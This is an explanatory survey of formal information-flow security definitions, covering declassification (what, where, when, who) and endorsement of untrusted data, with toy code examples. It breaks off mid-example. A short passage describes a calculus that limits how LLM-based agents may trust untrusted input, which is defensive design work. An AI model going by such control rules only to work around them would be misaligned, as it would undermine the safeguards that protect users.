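One way to describe what an observer knows is to sort the possible secrets into groups that look alike to her. Such a sorting is called an equivalence relation. Suppose the secret is a whole number from 0 to 15. If she knows nothing about it, all 16 numbers form one group. If she knows the number, each forms a group by itself. If she knows only its parity, which is whether it is odd or even, there are two groups of eight:

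m Parity n if and only if m mod 2 = n mod 2

Here m mod 2 is the remainder when m is divided by 2, so 4 and 10 belong together and 5 belongs elsewhere.

To check that a program reveals no more than parity, one assumes that the observer already knows the parity and tests whether she learns anything else. Write s(m) for the public output when the secret is m. The program passes if, for all m and n,

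m Parity n implies s(m) = s(n).

If a permission lets a program reveal only whether a secret is odd or even, the program must give the same output for all even secrets and the same output for all odd ones. A program that publishes whether the secret is greater than 7 fails this test, because 4 and 10 are both even but give different outputs. Noninterference is the same test with all 16 possible secrets in one group, so the output must be the same for every secret.

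Delimited release, a definition that Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, proposed, takes the groups from the program itself. Every expression inside a `declassify` counts as an "escape hatch", and information may leave only through the escape hatches. Write e(μ) for the value of an expression e in the starting memory μ. A program satisfies delimited release if, for all μ and ν from which it finishes,

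μ ~ ν, and e(μ) = e(ν) for every escape hatch e, implies μ′ ~ ν′.

The payroll program from earlier passes, because its only escape hatch is the average and it publishes only the average. This version does not:

```
salary2 := salary1
salary3 := salary1
published := declassify(average(salaries))
```

If the salaries start at 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000, the program publishes the first employee's salary, 30,000. If the first and third employees swap salaries, the true average is still 40,000, but the program publishes 50,000. The escape hatch has the same value in both starting memories but the public results differ, so delimited release rejects the program. The definition detects the leak because it evaluates escape hatches in the starting memory, before the program changes any values.

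Sabelfeld and Myers also describe an attack on an electronic wallet that holds a secret amount of money. A purchase reveals whether the wallet can cover the price:

```
if declassify(wallet >= price) then
    wallet := wallet - price
    spent := spent + price
```

This program satisfies delimited release when it runs once. But if an attacker runs it in a loop with prices of 8, 4, 2 and 1, on a wallet that holds 11, the wallet pays 8, cannot pay 4 with the 3 it has left, and then pays 2 and 1. The public variable `spent` has gone up by 11, which is everything the wallet held. Delimited release rejects the loop because the one escape hatch covers only a comparison between the starting balance and the starting price.

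Encryption exposes a weakness in the definition. Suppose a clinic scrambles a patient's record with a fixed key, in such a way that different records always give different results. A function like this is called one-to-one. The clinic then runs:

```
letter := declassify(scramble(record))
postscript := record
```

Delimited release accepts both lines. Two starting memories that agree on the scrambled record must also agree on the record, so the definition never compares two runs in which the postscripts differ. The patient agreed to release the scrambled record, but the clinic also sent its unscrambled contents. Sabelfeld and Sands show that any one-to-one function can be exploited this way, and that a similar trick works for hashes, the scrambled forms in which systems store passwords, whenever no other password has the same hash. The groups are based on what an observer could work out with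 unlimited time and computing power, so it makes no difference how hard the record is to unscramble.

Delimited release also cannot require that a program release either of two secrets but not both. If a public switch determines which secret the program releases, the definition counts both as released. Sabelfeld and Sands note that it can express some conditions by building them into the escape hatch expression. The escape hatch `secret * switch` reveals the secret only if the switch's initial value is not zero.

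### How much may cross

A permission could also set a limit on quantity. If all 16 numbers are equally likely, the observer begins with log₂ 16 = 4 bits of uncertainty. Once she knows which group the secret is in, log₂ of the group's size remains. Averaging over the groups gives these results:

| What the program releases | Groups | Bits revealed on average |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | one of 16 | 0 |
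| the parity | two of 8 | 1 |
| whether the secret is 7 | one of 1 and one of 15 | 0.34 |
| the secret | sixteen of 1 | 4 |

A single guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right, which reveals all 4 bits. Otherwise it rules out one number and reveals 4 − log₂ 15, or about 0.09 bits. The average is therefore 4/16 + (15/16) × 0.09, or about 0.34 bits.

An observer who keeps guessing learns the whole secret in at most 15 tries, and in 8.4 on average. The wallet attack needs only four questions because each comparison halves the remaining numbers. Limiting how much each answer reveals therefore gives little protection unless the number of answers is also limited.

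The average also depends on how likely each secret was to begin with. An observer who already gives 7 an even chance of being the secret learns a full bit by asking about 7. Sabelfeld and Sands mention a more cautious, worst-case measure by Lowe, which roughly amounts to counting the groups. By that measure, parity and a single guess reveal the same amount, since each makes two groups.

Neither measure identifies which information got out. The answers to "has she fainted?" and "is she pregnant?" each carry at most one bit, and a patient who allowed her clinic to release one bit would probably care which one. Quantity seems more useful as an extra limit on a permission than as the permission itself.

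The groups also don't show how quickly an observer can learn the secret. A rule that lets her compare the secret with any number she chooses produces, after enough comparisons, the same groups as a rule that gives her the secret directly. Relaxed noninterference, a definition by Li and Zdancewic, distinguishes the two rules by the form of the permitted function, on the grounds that guessing is much slower. As a result, it violates semantic consistency, the principle that rewriting code without changing its behaviour should not change whether it is secure.

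### Where it may cross

Sabelfeld and Sands distinguish two kinds of locality. Level locality concerns the path that information takes between security levels. For example, a policy may let information flow from a client to her lawyer and from the lawyer to a newspaper, but not directly from the client to the newspaper. Ordinary labels can't express this policy, because if they let information flow from A to B and from B to C, they also let it flow directly from A to C. Definitions that allow the indirect flow but not the direct one are called intransitive noninterference.

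Code locality concerns which statement in a program releases the information. Askarov and Sabelfeld, in *Localized Delimited Release*, give an example in which only the order is wrong. In the clinic's terms it would be:

```
letter := fainted
form := signed
letter := declassify(fainted)
```

Delimited release accepts this program because `fainted` is an escape hatch and the program reveals nothing else. But if the licence office can read the letter at any moment, it learns about the fainting before the patient has signed the form. A definition that restricts only what may be released treats the permitted information as already released when the program starts.

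Definitions that check only where a leak occurs don't limit what is leaked. Suppose a password checker should run `match := declassify(password = guess)`. If someone changes the line to `match := declassify(password)`, the program publishes the whole password, but these definitions still accept it because the leak occurs at a declassification.

Askarov and Sabelfeld combine the two dimensions by keeping a list of the escape hatches that a run has used so far. At each step, two runs must look alike to the public if their starting memories agree on everything in that list. When the clinic's program reaches its first line the list is empty, so the definition compares patients who have fainted with patients who haven't, and finds the leak. It also catches a leak that delimited release misses, in which the only declassification is in a branch that never runs:

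```
if true then public := secret * secret
else public := declassify(secret * secret)
```

Checking each dimension separately would work less well. Suppose a firm may publish its average salary now and must reveal every salary if it later goes bankrupt. A malicious program saves copies of the salaries, overwrites them all with the first employee's, declassifies the "average" and then restores the originals. When the firm goes bankrupt, the program releases the salaries as it should, but it has already revealed one employee's pay. *Controlling the What and Where of Declassification in Language-Based Security* (Mantel and Reinhard, 2007) proposes one condition for where and two for what, and Askarov and Sabelfeld report that the program passes all three. It passes because the early leak happens at a declassification and concerns a salary that the firm was going to reveal anyway. Localized delimited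 release rejects the program because it ties each piece of information to the point at which that information may leave.

Mantel and Reinhard's two "what" conditions differ in how they treat programs that are run in sequence. For example, a permission may cover the total of two salaries. A program that sets the first salary to 0 reveals nothing, and a program that publishes the total reveals only what is permitted. But if the total is published after the first salary is set to 0, it equals the second salary. One condition prevents this leak by rejecting the program that sets the salary to 0, even though it is harmless on its own. Adding a permission can therefore make a program that counted as secure count as insecure. The other condition accepts both programs, so it allows secure programs to be combined into an insecure one. Mantel and Reinhard regard this conflict as fundamental to controlling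 what a program releases.

The place where a permission applies can also be a block of code or a machine. *Report on safe information release* (Askarov, Barthe and colleagues, 2008) describes a permission that allows an expression to be released only while a particular block of code is running. *Information flow in a distributed security setting* (2019) covers programs that run across several sites, and restricts declassification between certain levels to sites that allow it. A hospital might use such a rule to let staff release records from its own computers but not from a laptop at home.

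### When it may cross

Sabelfeld and Sands distinguish three kinds of condition on time. One kind, based on time complexity, requires that an attacker cannot learn a whole secret in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the secret's length. Password guessing meets this condition if passwords are random. A 4-bit secret takes up to 15 guesses, and each extra bit roughly doubles that number, so a 128-bit secret takes up to about 3 × 10³⁸ guesses. The condition protects ordinary personal facts much less, because they tend to have few possible values, and an attacker needs only one guess to learn whether someone is pregnant.

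Probabilistic conditions require an attacker's chance of telling two secrets apart to stay below a small threshold. Sabelfeld and Sands somewhat tentatively classify these as conditions on time, because they make leaks infrequent. Askarov and colleagues add that an attacker would have to run the program many times to learn anything useful. This is reassuring only if something limits the number of runs. If each independent run has a one in 1,000 chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak in 1,000 runs is 63%.

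Relative conditions tie a release to another event. A software company, for example, may give a customer the key to a program once she has paid:

```
if paid then customer := declassify(key)
```

Specifying what or how much may be released does not capture this condition, because the key is the same before and after payment. Relative conditions are probably the closest of the three to how people attach conditions to a disclosure, as when a job applicant lets a firm contact her current employer only after the firm has made her an offer.

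Permissions that allow a release only after some event are hard to enforce. A checker has to establish that the event has happened whenever the program reaches the release, and that the event does not itself depend on a secret. If a clinic sends a patient's file to a specialist only after a test comes back positive, anyone who sees the envelope arrive knows the result without opening it.

In noninterference "until", which Chong and Myers introduced in 2004, the labels contain such conditions. For example, the key could start at the company's level, with a label that allows it to go down to the customer's level once she has paid and to become public once the company withdraws the product. Until the last of these conditions is met, varying the key must not change what the public sees. After that, the basic definition doesn't restrict the program at all, so a program could finish its last permitted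 release and then leak an unrelated secret.

Chong and Myers avoid this by applying their definition only to programs that an automatic checker has already accepted. As a result it rejects some programs that leak nothing, including ones that contain no declassification. Removing the checker cures that and lets the trailing leak back in. Sabelfeld and Sands tested both versions against their four principles, and Askarov and Sabelfeld did the same for localized delimited release:

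| Definition | Semantic consistency | Conservativity | Monotonicity of release | Non-occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delimited release | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Localized delimited release | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Intransitive noninterference | in part | yes | no | yes |
| Noninterference "until", with the checker | no | no | yes | yes |
| Noninterference "until", without it | in part | yes | no | no |

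"In part" means that the definition passes only if outsiders can notice differences that most observers would miss, such as a slight change in a program's speed. The row for intransitive noninterference uses Mantel and Sands's version. Mantel and Reinhard's later "where" condition is similar but also satisfies monotonicity.

Localized delimited release fails monotonicity for a fairly minor reason. It evaluates a declassification using the variable's initial value, so it can reject the release of a variable that once held a secret but now holds 0. Rejecting a harmless program is inconvenient, but it seems a smaller fault than delimited release's failure of non-occlusion, which allows leaks that the definition is meant to rule out.

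### Why "how" and "why" are not on the list

Sabelfeld and Sands considered adding "how" and "why" as dimensions, but decided that the existing ones already cover "how". If a policy allows a secret to leave only through a particular function, one can treat the function as a place in the code (where), look only at the information in its result (what), or limit how fast it releases that information (when).

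They agree that the reason for a release is important, but they think people settle it before anyone writes the program, so it belongs to the design of the software and varies between applications. This is sensible for code but less satisfying for people, who often give information for a purpose. A patient who mentions her fainting in order to get treatment might object if the same doctor used it to pick volunteers for a paid drug trial, even though no one new had learned anything. Enforcing her wish would require translating the purpose into limits on what the doctor's later decisions may depend on.

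### Knowledge cannot be taken back

The definitions so far mostly compare two runs of a program. Gradual release, which Askarov and Sabelfeld (2007) introduced in a paper of that name, follows what an observer learns during one run. Write K₀ for the set of starting memories that she considers possible before the program begins, and Kᵢ for those still possible after she has seen i public events. The program satisfies gradual release if

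Kᵢ = Kᵢ₋₁ for every event i that is not a declassification.

Suppose the secret is 11, one of 16 numbers an observer considers possible. If the program declassifies the parity, eight remain. The program may then publish the parity repeatedly, because this rules out nothing further, but it needs another declassification to publish whether the number is above 7. Broberg, van Delft and Sands (2015), in *The Anatomy and Facets of Dynamic Policies*, argue that definitions based on an observer's knowledge are more natural than those that compare two runs. Anyone explaining why two runs ought to look alike would end up saying that an observer could then deduce nothing about the secret, which the knowledge-based definitions require directly.

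Gradual release is mainly a rule about where. It accepts the line that declassifies a whole password, for instance. It can also disagree with localized delimited release, as it does about this program:

```
spare := secret
secret := 0
public := declassify(secret)
secret := spare
public := secret
```

The declassification publishes only a 0, and the program reveals the real secret in its last line. Localized delimited release accepts the program because the secret by then counts as released. Gradual release rejects it because the observer learns the secret when nothing is being declassified. The same disagreement could arise over whether a clinic kept to a patient's terms if she authorized it to send her file, and it sent an empty folder by the approved route and the file by ordinary post.

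Askarov and Sabelfeld extend the idea to encryption. A distributor can send out a large encrypted film file well before the premiere and release the key on the day. Viewers gain nothing useful until they have the key, so the distributor must time the key's release correctly. In their framework, declassifying something is equivalent to encrypting it with a fresh key and immediately publishing that key. The framework therefore distinguishes between releasing encrypted data and making it readable, a difference that delimited release ignores.

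Withdrawing a permission cannot undo what an observer has already learned. Each set of possibilities Kᵢ is contained in the previous set Kᵢ₋₁, because a new observation can rule out possibilities but never bring them back. If the patient withdraws the licence office's permission to know about her fainting after it has found out, its set of possibilities stays as small as before. She can still withdraw its permission to learn anything more, or to use or copy what it already knows.

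Broberg and colleagues show that even these remaining effects are open to interpretation, and give pairs of cases that pull in opposite directions:

- **Repeating a release.** If an intelligence agency has given a file to the army and later withdraws the permission, it seems harmless to send the same file again. If a shop has written a card number to a log and then wiped the log, writing it there again seems wrong.
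- **Permission that nobody used.** Suppose someone grants access to her data and withdraws it before the program sends any. If the recipient could read the data directly the whole time, it makes sense to treat it as released. If the recipient sees only what appears on a screen, it doesn't.
- **Passing information on.** A patient lets her hospital see her data while it is treating her. After she leaves, a new doctor joins, and the hospital shows him the file. Each step had permission when it happened, but at no time was her data allowed to go to him.

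Definitions based on an observer with perfect memory do not count the second entry in the shop's log as a leak, because such an observer learns nothing from it. Askarov and Chong dealt with this by considering observers who forget. If a clerk at the licence office has forgotten about the fainting, he learns of it again from a second letter, which counts as a leak unless there is a current permission. But a rule that had to hold for every possible forgetful observer would have to cover some that Askarov and Chong describe as wilfully stupid, and Broberg and colleagues report that choosing a reasonable set of observers was still partly an open problem. This matters for people because much of the practical value of withdrawing consent comes from people forgetting and organisations deleting files.

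In one of their examples, two employees, Bob and Carla, let a report include the average of their salaries, which is 40,000. Carla then withdraws her permission, and the report adds Bob's salary of 30,000. Any reader can now work out that Carla earns 50,000. Bob's permission covers adding his salary, but Carla's refusal seems to forbid it. All the definitions that Broberg and colleagues surveyed allow it. In *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited*, Eggert and van der Meyden (2016) develop both readings in a different model, one based on what a policy permits and the other on what it prohibits by leaving a permission out. They prove that the readings differ in general and identify the conditions under which they agree.

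### Permissions that change while a program runs

Broberg and colleagues also revise the scheme of dimensions. They object that level locality and code locality have little to do with each other, and that "where" and "when" often coincide. A poker program in the lecture slides *Dimensions of Declassification in Theory and Practice* supports the second objection. The slides list the program's 14 releases by what, who and where. In one of them, a player releases a secret encryption key at "verification", which is a stage of the game and so a time as much as a place.

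They suggest considering the dimensions separately at each of three levels of control. The lowest level is the set of flows that could ever be allowed, such as from a patient to her doctor or her insurer. The next determines which of these flows are allowed at the moment, for instance because she has signed a form. The highest governs how the allowed flows may change, including who may alter the form. They place "what" at the lowest level, and "who", "when" and the choice of statement at the upper two.

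The highest level can express rules about past flows that no single permission can express. Under a strict "Chinese wall" policy, for example, once information from one company has reached a consultant, nothing may ever flow from him to that company's competitor.

*Very Static Enforcement of Dynamic Policies* (2015) presents a way to check programs against changing policies. The method works out which inputs each output depends on at each point in a program. This analysis can be done before anyone has chosen a policy, and its results can be used to check several policies.

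*Sound Enforcement of Dynamic Release Information Flow Policy* (Ching and Zhang, 2026) uses a single form of label for permissions that loosen, tighten or do both. A label consists of a condition, a level that applies while the condition holds and another that applies when it doesn't. It also records whether information already released may be used again after the rules tighten. In a library, Alice may read a book and take notes until she returns it. Afterwards she may not reopen the book but can keep her notes, so the label is "persistent". A shop may use a card number until the sale is complete, and after that nobody may use it or any copy, so the label is "transient". A volunteer who leaves a medical study might want a persistent label for averages the researchers have already published and a transient one for her own file.

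This lets each label specify how repeated releases are handled, as Broberg and colleagues suggested in 2015. Ching and Zhang proved that any program their checker accepts obeys its labels in every run. They built the checker as an extension of the programming language Rust and used it to verify a conference reviewing system and a version of the electronic voting system Civitas.

Their labels specify when information may cross better than they specify what may cross. In an auction example, the program keeps all bids secret until the bidding closes and then publishes the highest. The losing bid has the same label as the winning one, so the label would also allow the program to publish the losing bid after the close. Bidders who had agreed only to announcing the winning price would need a further limit on what may cross.

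## Who controls a release, and can an outsider steer it?

The simplest way to control who releases a secret is to give it an owner. In the decentralized label model, which Myers and Liskov introduced in 1997, a confidentiality label names an owner and the readers that owner permits. Several owners can restrict the same data, and a reader then needs permission from all of them. Suppose a patient lets her doctor and her insurer read her record, but the hospital, also an owner, permits only the patient and the doctor. Under Chong and Myers's rules in *Decentralized Robustness*, the insurer cannot read it. Each owner can relax only its own restriction, as Lux and Mantel explain, so the patient cannot give the insurer access by herself.

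Ownership determines who may order a release, but other people can still influence what the order does. The shop that logs four digits of a card number at each purchase might run this line:

```
log := declassify(four_digits(card, start))
```

The card's owner has authorized the line, and nobody else can declassify the number. But a purchaser who can read the log and supply `start` can collect the whole number, four digits at a time. Sabelfeld and Sands regard assurance against this kind of abuse as the key concern about ownership-based models. Zdancewic makes a similar point about checkers that verify only that a program has enough authority for its declassifications. Untrusted information that the program uses may still cause it to release secrets unintentionally.

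### Robust declassification

Zdancewic and Myers proposed robust declassification in 2001 to rule out such steering. Their definition covers systems that move from one state to another, and compares a passive attacker, who only watches, with an active one, who also changes the system. As Sabelfeld and Sands state the condition, if a passive attacker cannot distinguish two memories that differ only in their secrets, then no active attacker can either.

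This program fails the condition:

```
p := u * s
```

Here `s` is secret and `p` is public. The variable `u` is also public, starts at 0, and is open to the attacker to change. The final value of `p` is then:

| | `s` is 4 | `s` is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker only watches, so `u` is 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The attacker sets `u` to 1 | 4 | 5 |

The watcher sees 0 whatever the secret is, and learns nothing. The attacker who sets `u` to 1 can read the secret from `p`.

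The program `p := s` is robust even though it reveals the whole secret to a watcher, because an attacker who changes `u` learns nothing more. Robust declassification restricts who controls a release but does not limit what is released. Lux and Mantel object that it permits any leak that occurs regardless of what the attacker does, so it fails their test of noninterference up to the first declassification. `p := s` contains no declassification, so a monitor that halted programs at their first declassification would never halt it. Sabelfeld and Sands nevertheless credit robust declassification with conservativity, the principle that a program without declassifications must satisfy noninterference. That seems right only if a separate check ensures that programmers mark every leak as a declassification.

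The condition is still useful because it simplifies the rest of a security review. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, point out that if a program is robust, a reviewer can judge whether its releases are intended by considering only what happens when the attacker does nothing, rather than every possible attack.

### Robustness for programs

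Myers and colleagues adapted the condition to programs by leaving holes in the trusted code, where an attacker may insert code of his own. The inserted code may read and change only variables that are both public and untrusted, and it may not declassify anything. Write c[a] for the program c with the attack a in its holes. The program is robust if, for all memories μ and ν and all attacks a and a′,

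c[a] looks the same from μ and ν implies c[a′] looks the same from μ and ν.

Two runs look the same if they make the same sequence of changes to public variables. Each test of the condition uses four runs, one for each combination of two memories and two attacks, like the four cells of the table above.

The definition compares any two attacks because doing nothing can be a misleading baseline. In this example the attacker can change `x` after the first line:

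```
x := 1
while x > 0 do nothing
if x = 0 then p := declassify(s)
```

If the attacker does nothing, the loop never ends and the program releases nothing. Setting `x` to 0 causes a release, and setting it to −1 lets the program finish without one, so the attacker controls whether the release happens. The first half of the condition also requires both runs to finish. Otherwise an attack that made a program hang would reveal nothing, and every other attack would look like a gain by comparison.

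An attacker can also exploit a legitimate release to learn about a different secret. Suppose a program gives a password checker some other secret number in place of the password, and lets the attacker choose the guess. If the secret is either 2 or 3, a guess of 0 fails either way, but a guess of 2 reveals which it is. The program is therefore not robust. Myers and colleagues note that it still counts as secure under a typical form of intransitive noninterference, which controls the route a release takes.

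Their automatic checker adds two requirements at each declassification. The data must be trusted, which means that the attacker cannot have affected what is in it. The decision to reach that line must also be trusted, so any test that leads to it may depend only on trusted variables. The first requirement excludes `p := declassify(u * s)`, and the second excludes `if u = 1 then p := declassify(s)`. An earlier checker by Zdancewic had only the second requirement, and accepted programs like this one:

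```
if u = 1 then chosen := secret1
else chosen := secret2
p := declassify(chosen)
```

The last line runs whatever the attacker does, but he has already picked the secret that it will publish.

Myers and colleagues proved that every program their checker accepts is robust, but the checker also rejects some robust programs. One such program runs `p := declassify(s)` and then `q := declassify(u * s)`, where `s` is secret and `u` is untrusted. The first line reveals all of `s` under every attack, so the attacker gains nothing by changing `u`. The checker rejects the program anyway because the second line declassifies a value that depends on `u`.

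### When anyone might be the attacker

These definitions assume a single attacker, but people who share a system often distrust one another. Chong and Myers give the example of ten consecutive auctions in which Alice and Bob submit secret bids. Once both bids are in, the program declassifies them and computes the winner. Alice may worry that Bob will get her bid declassified before he submits his own, and then win every auction with the lowest bid that beats hers. He might also replace the value stored as her bid with her credit card number, which the program would publish. Bob has the same worries about Alice, and both may worry about the auctioneer.

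Chong and Myers therefore require robustness against every principal. They work out each principal's power from the labels, which record, for example, what Alice believes Bob can read or influence. They also added their rules to Jif, a Java-based programming language that tracks information flow.

Lux and Mantel consider a different case, in which the same person may trigger a release by one route but not by another. In their example, a video store delivers a film once the bank confirms payment. Preferred customers needn't wait for the bank if they order at the vending machine in the store, but they must wait if they order on the website, because the owner does not fully trust its login. A program can respect this policy by handling the two routes separately. If it instead stores the customer's details in the same variable for both routes and then checks whether the customer is preferred,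 someone on the website can obtain a film without the bank's confirmation.

Lux and Mantel give each declassification a list of input channels that must not affect whether it happens. Robust declassification cannot express this policy because it does not specify which channels may influence each release. Similarly, a patient might disclose something when asked in the consulting room but not when asked the same thing by telephone.

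### Letting outsiders choose

Sometimes an outsider is supposed to influence a release. A company that sells information might run:

```
if choice = 1 then sold := declassify(report1)
else sold := declassify(report2)
```

The buyer supplies `choice`, so the program is not robust, but the company doesn't mind which report the buyer picks as long as he pays. Myers and colleagues therefore have the program endorse the choice first. They do the same in the game Battleship, where each player hides ships on a grid and the opponent picks squares to fire at. The program endorses the opponent's move, because any move is acceptable, and then discloses what is on that one square.

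Their weaker condition, qualified robustness, keeps the earlier definition but treats an endorsement as if it could produce any value, and compares the sets of results that could follow. Two attacks that differ only in an endorsed value produce the same set, so the difference between them no longer violates the condition. The checker also requires the decision to perform each endorsement to be trusted. Otherwise, an attacker could control whether the program endorses a value and, through that value, whether it releases a secret.

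Treating endorsed values as arbitrary can hide leaks, which is the problem of occlusion again. Suppose the attacker controls `n` and `switch` in this program:

```
n := n mod 2
checked := endorse(n)
if checked > 42 then p := declassify(s)
if switch = 1 then p := declassify(s)
```

In any real run `checked` is 0 or 1, so the third line never releases anything. The last line releases the secret only if the attacker wants it to, which is what robustness should prevent. But qualified robustness treats 43 as a possible value of `checked`. The third line might then release the secret under every attack, so the attacker appears to gain nothing from the last line, and the definition accepts the program.

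The checker still rejects it, because an untrusted variable controls the last line. Myers and colleagues also suggest letting the attacker insert code immediately before each endorsement, so that he could supply any value. They give a second program that the definition wrongly accepts, which endorses two secrets and lets the attacker choose which one to publish. The definition ignores the original values of both secrets from the moment of endorsement, so it does not detect that his choice matters. They leave a stronger definition to future work.

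### Attacker control and attacker impact

Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, proposed a replacement definition of robustness that also covers programs that never finish. Under the earlier definition, such programs are automatically robust because the comparison starts from runs that finish. A web server meant to run indefinitely could therefore release secrets at an attacker's request and still count as robust.

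Their account follows what the attacker knows after each public event, as gradual release does. Attacker control at a given moment is the set of attacks that would have led to the same releases so far. A large set means that the attacker's choices have made little difference. Suppose the secret is 7 and the attacker may set `guess` to any whole number from 0 to 15:

```
answer := declassify(guess < secret)
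copy := declassify(secret)
```

If the attacker sets `guess` to 5, the first line publishes "yes". Seven of the 16 possible guesses, 0 to 6, produce that answer. Attacker control therefore shrinks from 16 attacks to seven, counting only attacks that set `guess`.

To decide whether a program is robust, Askarov and Myers also define release control. At a given moment, this is the set of attacks that match the events so far and go on either to produce another release or to finish the program. Write R▷ for release control just before a release and R for attacker control just after it. The program is robust if, at every release,

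R▷ ⊆ R.

Every attack that could still lead to a release must therefore lead to the same release. In the example, R▷ contains all 16 attacks and R contains seven, so the program is not robust. Swapping the two lines makes it robust, because `copy` then reveals the secret first and the answer about the guess adds nothing. Both orders satisfy the earlier definition, since the whole secret comes out in the end. The new definition therefore depends partly on where a release happens, as well as on who controls it.

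An attacker who makes a program hang before it releases anything has only denied himself information, and Askarov and Myers disregard such attacks. Hanging can also be informative, however:

```
while guess > secret do nothing
p := 1
```

An attacker who detects that this program has hung learns that the secret is smaller than the guess. The program therefore violates the version of Askarov and Myers's condition for attackers who can detect hanging, but it satisfies their version for attackers who cannot.

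They also stop treating endorsed values as arbitrary. Their definition records the value the program endorsed and compares only attacks that lead to that same value. In the program with `n` and `switch`, the test for a number above 42 then never succeeds, so it cannot hide the leak in the last line. The definition also limits what an endorsement permits. If a program endorses the answer to `guess < secret1`, it may publish that answer, but it may not then publish `guess < secret2`, because two guesses that give the same answer about the first secret can give different answers about the second. If the program endorses the guess itself, it may publish a comparison that uses it.

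In another of their examples, a service withholds new data until an embargo ends, but it checks whether the embargo has ended using a request time that the customer supplies. A customer can therefore get the data early by entering a later time. The program becomes acceptable if it first compares the request time with a trusted clock and endorses that time only if it is not in the future.

Attacker impact applies the same approach to integrity. It is the set of attacks that would have caused the same sequence of changes to trusted variables, so a smaller set means a more powerful attacker. If a program runs `trusted := untrusted` and the attacker can supply any of 16 numbers, only one of them produces any given result. The associated robustness condition rejects this program but accepts `trusted := endorse(untrusted)`, because the comparison leaves out attacks that supply other values. Askarov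 and Myers's checker also rejects this program:

```
if untrusted1 = 1 then trusted := endorse(untrusted2)
```

Here the outsider decides whether the endorsement happens. In the consultation, the doctor could propose any dose, but the patient would have to control whether she adopts it.

### Delegating the right to release

An owner may want someone else to make these decisions for her. In Chong and Myers's version of the decentralized label model, a principal can delegate authority to another, who then "acts for" the first. Delegation passes along a chain, so if the patient delegates to her husband and he delegates to a lawyer, the lawyer also acts for the patient, even if the two have never met.

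*An Algebraic Approach to Asymmetric Delegation and Polymorphic Label Inference* (Ren, Acay and Myers, 2025) separates two kinds of authority that a principal can delegate. Delegating confidentiality lets another person see everything the delegator can see. Delegating integrity means trusting that whatever the other person accepts is free of malicious changes. The patient could then let her husband read her file without trusting him to decide what the clinic sends to her insurer. She could also trust her doctor with that decision without letting him see everything she can see.

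Their main example is a problem in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing how much they have. A program compares the two figures and declassifies the answer to both. The difficulty is that each of them supplies one of the figures. If Alice could run the program repeatedly with false figures, she could home in on Bob's wealth, much as the attacker did with the electronic wallet. The program therefore needs an assumption, which Ren and colleagues write in one line:

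```
assume Alice = Bob for integrity
```

Alice and Bob now trust each other to enter honest figures, but not with each other's secrets. The checker requires any data that a program downgrades to be at least as trusted as it is secret. The answer contains information about both people's secrets and either of them could corrupt it, so it passes this test only under the assumption that they trust each other's figures.

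Ren and colleagues explain the effect of delegation by counting possible attackers. For integrity, there are four cases: the attacker controls neither person, only Alice, only Bob, or both. If Alice and Bob trust each other, the cases where the attacker controls only one of them are ruled out. Ren and colleagues prove that adding a delegation never makes a secure program insecure, because it only removes attackers from consideration. But delegation doesn't make anyone more honest, so if Alice lies about her wealth despite Bob's trust, the guarantee doesn't cover what she learns.

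They treat delegations as fixed while the program runs. If a program can create new ones as it runs, an attacker may try to influence who receives authority rather than the release itself. An earlier model called FLAM has a condition against this, robust authorization, but Ren and colleagues point out that it is a set of proof rules with no separate account of what the rules guarantee.

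## When is it safe to start trusting something that came from outside?

Robust declassification stops an outsider from influencing what a program releases, but the program can bypass this protection by endorsing the outsider's data first. That was harmless in Battleship, where any move is acceptable. In other programs an endorsement can give an attacker that influence, so endorsements need their own conditions.

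### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands suggest at the end of their survey that their four dimensions apply to endorsement too. "What" is the part of the data that becomes trusted. The patient might trust her doctor's letter about her dose but not about the best local pharmacy. "Where" can mean the path the data takes, so a hospital might trust a drug company's claims only after its own pharmacist has reviewed them. It can also mean a place in the code, so the hospital's programmers might allow endorsement at only one statement.

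"When" ties trust to an event. Sabelfeld and Sands's example is a digital signature, a code attached to a message that only the holder of a particular key should be able to produce:

```
if signature_valid(letter) then advice := endorse(letter)
```

The check doesn't change the letter, but it gives the program evidence of who wrote it. Conditions based on computing time were useful for describing password guessing but seem less natural here. One could require data to stay untrusted throughout any computation of reasonable length, but Sabelfeld and Sands don't see an obvious use for that.

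The proposed condition for "who" is robust endorsement, which requires that untrusted data not influence the decision to endorse. A patient would break this condition if she trusted a leaflet because of advice on an anonymous website.

Taken strictly, the signature check breaks it as well, because the result of the check depends on the untrusted letter. Changing the order of operations may resolve this. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe a programming language for software agents that run on large language models. In their language, an endorsement cannot make data more trusted than the decision that led to it. A program that tested an untrusted value and then endorsed it inside the branch would therefore achieve nothing. Their solution is to endorse a copy first and test the copy:

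```
copy := endorse(untrusted)
if copy is on the list then trusted := copy
```

The program now decides to endorse before looking at the data, and uses the copy only if it passes the test. The same order should work for signatures. An outsider can still decide whether to send a letter that passes, but the programmer meant to leave him that choice.

The list also limits how much an outsider can contribute. If the list has n entries, one endorsement lets in at most log₂ n bits that the outsider chooses, which is 1 bit for a yes-or-no answer and 3 bits for one of eight categories. Garby and colleagues have not yet formally proved this limit.

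### When one endorsement leads to another

Once a program has endorsed some outside data, decisions based on that data count as trusted, and they can lead to further endorsements. Garby and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two programs, which in simplified form are:

```
if endorse(u1) then result := endorse(u2) else result := nothing
```

```
result := endorse(if u1 then u2 else nothing)
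```

Both programs produce the same result with the same label. But in the upper program the outsider's `u1` determines whether `u2` is endorsed, while the lower one always performs exactly one endorsement. A definition that considers only results cannot distinguish them, which is why Garby and colleagues do not yet have a precise definition of robust endorsement. They do have a practical safeguard, which permanently marks everything a program endorses and anything computed from marked data. The program stops if it tries to endorse marked data again, so outside influence cannot gain trust in several small steps.

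### A password guess that nobody made

Robust endorsement does not prevent a different kind of attack, which Cecchetti and colleagues demonstrated with their password checker:

```
checked := endorse(guess)
match := (checked = password)
answer := declassify(match)
```

The password is secret and trusted. The guess is untrusted, and a programmer might reasonably label it secret too, since people don't want others to read what they type. The guess affects what the last line releases, so the program endorses it, as robust declassification requires.

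Suppose the password is "heron" and the attacker doesn't know it. Faulty or malicious code elsewhere in the program then supplies the guess:

```
guess := password
```

The attack proceeds as follows:

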